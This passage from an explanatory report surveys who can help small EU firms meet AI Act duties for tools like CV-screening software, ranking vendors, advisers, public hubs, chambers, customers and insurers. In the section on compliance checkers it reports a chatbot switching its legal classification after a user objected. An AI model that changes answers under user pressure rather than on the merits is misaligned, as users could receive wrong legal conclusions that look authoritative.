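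Some hedging is right, because the law has many conditions and rarely allows a flat answer, and scientific prose is a poor standard for legal advice. The researchers object more persuasively that the reports don't distinguish doubts about the law from missing facts that the user could supply. A useful report would give a provisional answer, name the missing fact and explain how it would change the answer. A confident report can also be wrong. The TÜV Risk Navigator hedged least, in 34% of sentences, but it classified any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only certain uses by law enforcement.

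None of the 12 checkers tested whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. An owner who misunderstands a question will get a wrong result that looks official, and one who dislikes the result can change the answers until the tool gives a result they like. In one conversation, a chatbot changed a system's classification from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The new classification was correct, but a chatbot that changes its answer this easily could also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

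The study measured coverage and wording, and did not set out a legally correct answer for every case. It also had no case quite like the logistics company's, because the user in its CV-screening example was the provider. Some of its results are already dated. One chatbot misclassified a system when running on GPT-4o but classified it correctly on GPT-5, and both models are now old. Many owners will probably skip the checkers and ask a general AI assistant, which by now should make fewer legal mistakes. But the assistant can use only what the owner tells it, and an owner who doesn't realise that "the tool that sorts applications" matters won't mention it.

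Tao and colleagues recommend using checkers for orientation and never as evidence of compliance. That seems right, but a printed report would look convincing, and an owner might file it and do nothing else.

### Products and advisers that firms pay for

AiActs' *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*, one of the products now on offer, matches a customer's answers with provisions of the Act, links the results to the legal text and keeps AI-written interpretation separate from them. These features are sensible, but the sales pitch contains an arithmetic error. AiActs puts the cost of a legal audit at 10,000 to 50,000 euros and calls this 2.5% to 10% of the funds of a start-up that has raised 2 million, when it is actually 0.5% to 2.5%.

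AiActs also advertises the Act's maximum fine of 35 million euros, many times the most the logistics company could be fined. Its audit price is a poor guide for this company too, because the service is aimed at firms with their own AI products. A haulier with one piece of CV software needs someone to explain about two pages of law and look at how the manager works. In the earlier example, that advice cost 1,600 euros.

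Suppliers of privacy software are well placed to sell AI modules, since many small firms already pay them for a cookie banner. OneTrust, for example, sells AI governance software alongside its consent products. Such a module can list a firm's AI tools, store the vendors' instructions and send a reminder when training is due. This is useful to a company with 200 tools, but the logistics company has only three and could list them on a sheet of paper. The module also runs separately from the CV software, so it can record that the company has named an overseer but not whether that person reads any CVs.

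External data protection officers (DPOs) know their clients better. If about 30% of the roughly 700,000 organisations with a registered DPO use an outside one, these officers have about 210,000 clients. Those clients are a small share of all firms, but many of them handle sensitive data. The officer may already check the CV software for GDPR compliance, and could ask about oversight on the same visit.

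Time limits how much AI work a data protection officer can take on. For an officer who spends 20 hours a year on each of 80 clients, adding five hours of AI work per client would mean dropping 16 clients, raising the fee, or doing everything else faster, which is the easiest of the three to hide. The officer also shouldn't choose or oversee the software, because that would create a conflict of interest.

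Accountants and tax advisers reach far more small firms than any of these specialists. Few of them know the AI Act, but they could ask every client once a year whether it uses software to choose staff, grade pupils or assess creditworthiness. The question takes a minute and would find many of the firms with high-risk systems, which are now hard to identify. Accountants could then refer those firms to someone who knows the Act, though they may be tempted to sell their other clients a template policy they don't need.

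The work a firm pays an adviser to do probably matters more than the adviser's profession. Many of the caterers in Yapp and Fairman's study never reviewed the hazard plans that outsiders had helped them write. The logistics company would get more for its money from an adviser who spends two hours running the exercise with 20 old applications than from one who writes a 30-page policy. But the policy is easier to sell because the owner can see it.

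### Public help desks and innovation hubs

When the EU softened the AI literacy duty in July 2026, it placed more of the work on public bodies. According to recital 8 of the amending regulation, the Commission and member states should offer training, information and exchanges of good practice. Public help has the advantage that its providers have nothing to sell.

The Commission already runs a website with its checker, a searchable version of the Act and a form for sending questions to experts. The website opened in three languages, with all 24 official EU languages due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*. The Bundesnetzagentur (2025) opened the German service desk in July 2025. It has an interactive "compliance compass" that firms can use to check whether the Act applies to them.

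A help desk can't settle questions the law leaves open. *The Service Desk of the Federal Network Agency*, by the German law firm HÄRTING, points out that these unanswered questions are one reason small firms struggle to find the time and budget for AI compliance. But the questions a desk receives could show where the guidance is failing. If 500 employers ask what "competence" means, publishing one worked answer would also help many employers who hadn't asked.

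The Bundesnetzagentur also handles complaints and can impose penalties, so an owner who suspects a breach may be afraid to describe it to the service desk. Combining advice with enforcement did work for caterers, most of whom learned the rules from the inspector who could also take action against them. But a caterer can't avoid the inspector, whereas the logistics company has to decide to contact the agency. Letting firms ask anonymously would make that easier.

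The EU funds European Digital Innovation Hubs, regional centres that help small firms and public bodies in person. They can test technology there before buying it, train staff and get advice on finance. The hubs cover nearly 90% of European regions, according to the Joint Research Centre. *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026) puts the EU's contribution at 375.2 million euros for 162 hubs, or about 2.3 million each.

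European Digital Innovation Hubs will now have to give basic information about the AI Act. The EU's 2026 funding call, reproduced in Ideal-ist's *Consolidation of the Network of European Digital Innovation Hubs*, requires each hub to run a first-line AI help desk. Hubs may concentrate on particular clients, so a region could have one that mainly serves municipalities and schools, which need help with the fundamental rights assessment.

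So far the hubs have reached few firms. The EDIH Network (2025) reported almost 21,500 SMEs and 2,600 public bodies as clients by mid-May 2025. A much older EU service, the Enterprise Europe Network (2026), advises more than 250,000 SMEs a year, mainly on foreign markets, business partners and innovation. The Brussels Times' *EU SMEs climb in 2025, but AI adoption exposes a stark divide* puts the number of SMEs in Europe at 34 million:

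| Service | SMEs or businesses reached | Compared with 34 million SMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Europe Network | Over 250,000 a year | 1 in 136 each year |
| Digital Europe, the programme that funds the hubs | Over 55,100 businesses by the end of 2024 | 1 in 617 in total |
| European Digital Innovation Hubs | Almost 21,500 by May 2025 | 1 in 1,580 in total |

These ratios are approximate, partly because the hubs also serve countries outside the EU. Very few of the contacts can have been about the AI Act. Simmonds and colleagues also list low awareness of the programme among its problems, so a firm that has never heard of the AI Act probably doesn't know about its local hub either.

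The hubs report little about the results of their work. The EDIH Network counted 44,000 services, about 16,000 assessments of clients' digital maturity, and 435 badges awarded to its own hubs, but these figures don't show whether clients made better decisions afterwards.

The hubs could still help with high-risk systems, because so few small firms use them. Suppose each of the 168 hubs had one full-time AI Act adviser who worked 1,600 hours a year and spent four hours with each client. Together, the advisers could see 67,200 organisations a year. By the earlier guess, Germany has about 7,500 deployers of high-risk systems. Even if the whole EU had ten times as many, the advisers could see about 90% of them in a year. Four hours is enough to read the vendor's instructions together and test the overseer on some old cases. However, the hubs would first have to find these firms, and the vendors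 have the customer lists.

### Chambers of commerce and trade associations

Businesses in Germany, Austria and Luxembourg generally have to belong to a chamber of commerce, so if the logistics company is German, its chamber already has its address. Chambers also take part in many of the consortia that run innovation hubs, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *Digital Europe*.

Chambers of commerce and public bodies usually help by passing on information. The Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce's *European Commission launches the AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* told members about the Commission's tools, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, has done much the same on its website. In September 2025, the Bavarian chambers held a webinar with slides from the Bundesnetzagentur (2025). A month later, Austria's AI service desk, part of the country's telecoms and broadcasting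 regulator, gave a talk to businesses through the Vienna chamber (slides in Schreiber, 2025, *Der AI Act …und seine unmittelbare Bedeutung für Unternehmen*).

A webinar reaches the members who are already interested. Having a firm's address is not enough to make it aware of the law. The Dutch Chamber of Commerce keeps the register in which practically every Dutch business must appear, yet half of the entrepreneurs it surveyed in 2025 didn't know the AI Act.

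Such material also goes out of date. The slides from the Bavarian webinar quote the original Article 4, with its "sufficient level" of AI literacy. So does the guide from TRAIBER.NRW, a project for car suppliers supported by employers' associations and the trade union IG Metall. The German government funded the project with 4.1 million euros until the end of 2025, half a year before the EU changed the duty. A company that saved either document would now be working from the old rule. The mistake is harmless here because it leads to more training than the law requires, but an outdated list of high-risk uses could do real damage.

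Trade associations could do more than chambers because their members use similar tools. An association of hauliers could write one guide to good oversight of driver recruitment, with sample CVs and typical errors, for every member to use. It would be the equivalent of the Food Standards Agency's pack for caterers. But members pay for the association and expect it to argue for lighter rules, so it may describe the duty as narrowly as the wording allows.

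### Large customers

A supermarket chain can require a logistics company to answer questions about AI as a condition of its contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) describes how European customers pass the Act's demands on to suppliers in Africa, through means including procurement questionnaires, warranties, audit clauses, duties to report incidents, and indemnities (promises to cover the customer's losses). These clauses don't by themselves make the supplier subject to the Act, but a supplier that refuses them may lose the business.

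The study analyses laws and documents, so it can't show how often customers impose such terms or check the answers. It also treats the high-risk rules as applicable since August 2026, although the Omnibus postponed them. A customer that made the same mistake would demand evidence from suppliers sixteen months too early.

The same pressure should work within the EU, but customers mostly ask about things that could hurt them. The supermarket has good reason to worry about late deliveries and leaked data but little reason to care which drivers get an interview, so its questionnaire is more likely to improve the company's data security than its oversight of hiring.

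Questionnaires also take time. If six customers each send 50 questions a year, and each question takes three minutes, the office manager spends 15 hours on the answers. That is more than twice the time it would take to check ten low-ranked CVs for each of the year's eight vacancies. Okoro and Radeljić recommend that customers keep their demands proportionate and that business associations develop shared materials. A single standard form would save most of the 15 hours. One good question to include would be when the company last tested its overseer, because the company couldn't copy the answer from a bought-in policy.

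Public bodies can use contracts to press vendors. In March 2025, a group of experts supported by the Commission published model clauses for public buyers of AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. A single village has little bargaining power, but 200 municipalities that buy together could insist on readable logs and a notice that appears by default. Because the transition periods are long, it matters that they could demand these features before the law requires them.

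### Insurers

Most small firms already have some business insurance, and insurers lose money when a customer causes harm that their policy covers. Cyber insurers therefore ask applicants about security measures such as multi-factor authentication. An insurer that covers employers against discrimination claims could ask whether a person checks how hiring software ranks job candidates.

An insurance discount works only if harm leads to claims. An applicant who doesn't know that software ranked them 143rd won't sue, so the insurer has no loss to prevent. A 10% discount on a policy of 800 euros a year would also save the company only 80 euros, while checking ten low-ranked CVs per vacancy costs it about 267 euros. The insurer can't pay for a visit out of such a small premium, so it has to rely on a form.

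A false answer on the form can be expensive, however. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the cyber policy of an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services, after a ransomware attack. According to Travelers, the company had said it used multi-factor authentication for its important systems but had protected only its firewall. An owner who knows of such cases has a reason to put the declared measures in place. But insurers could also simply exclude claims that involve AI, and they would then have no reason to care how a firm uses it.

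### Which of them will matter most

This ranking is a judgement, because hardly any of these services have been tested for their effect on small deployers. "Reach" is the number of small deployers a candidate already deals with. "Contribution" is how much it is likely to improve function and effect where it gets involved.

| Candidate | Reach | Contribution | Main reason for its place on contribution |
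|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendors | 1 | 1 | They control the screen, the logs and the notices |
| Chambers and trade associations | 2 | 6 | They mostly pass on general information |
| Accountants, external DPOs and consultants | 3 | 3 | They can test the overseer, but documents are easier to sell |
| Insurers | 4 | 7 | They rely on forms, and few applicants make claims |
| Free checkers and AI assistants | 5 | 5 | They can explain duties but can't see how the firm works |
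| Privacy-software firms | 6 | 8 | Their products mainly produce records |
| Large customers | 7 | 4 | They can force changes but mostly care about other risks |
| Public help desks and innovation hubs | 8 | 2 | They can give independent help in person |

Vendors come first on both counts despite their conflict of interest, because a better default reaches every customer, including those who have never heard of the AI Act. Their lead is much larger for notices and logs than for oversight, because a vendor can do nearly all the work on notices, while oversight needs a manager who is willing to spend the time, even with an excellent screen.

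The public hubs, by contrast, offer independent advice but have few clients. A vendor could help them reach more by giving each new customer the address of the nearest hub and a free session on overseeing the software. The vendor wouldn't have to share its customer list, and the logistics company would hear of the offer in the week it starts using the product, before the office manager gets used to reading only the first page.
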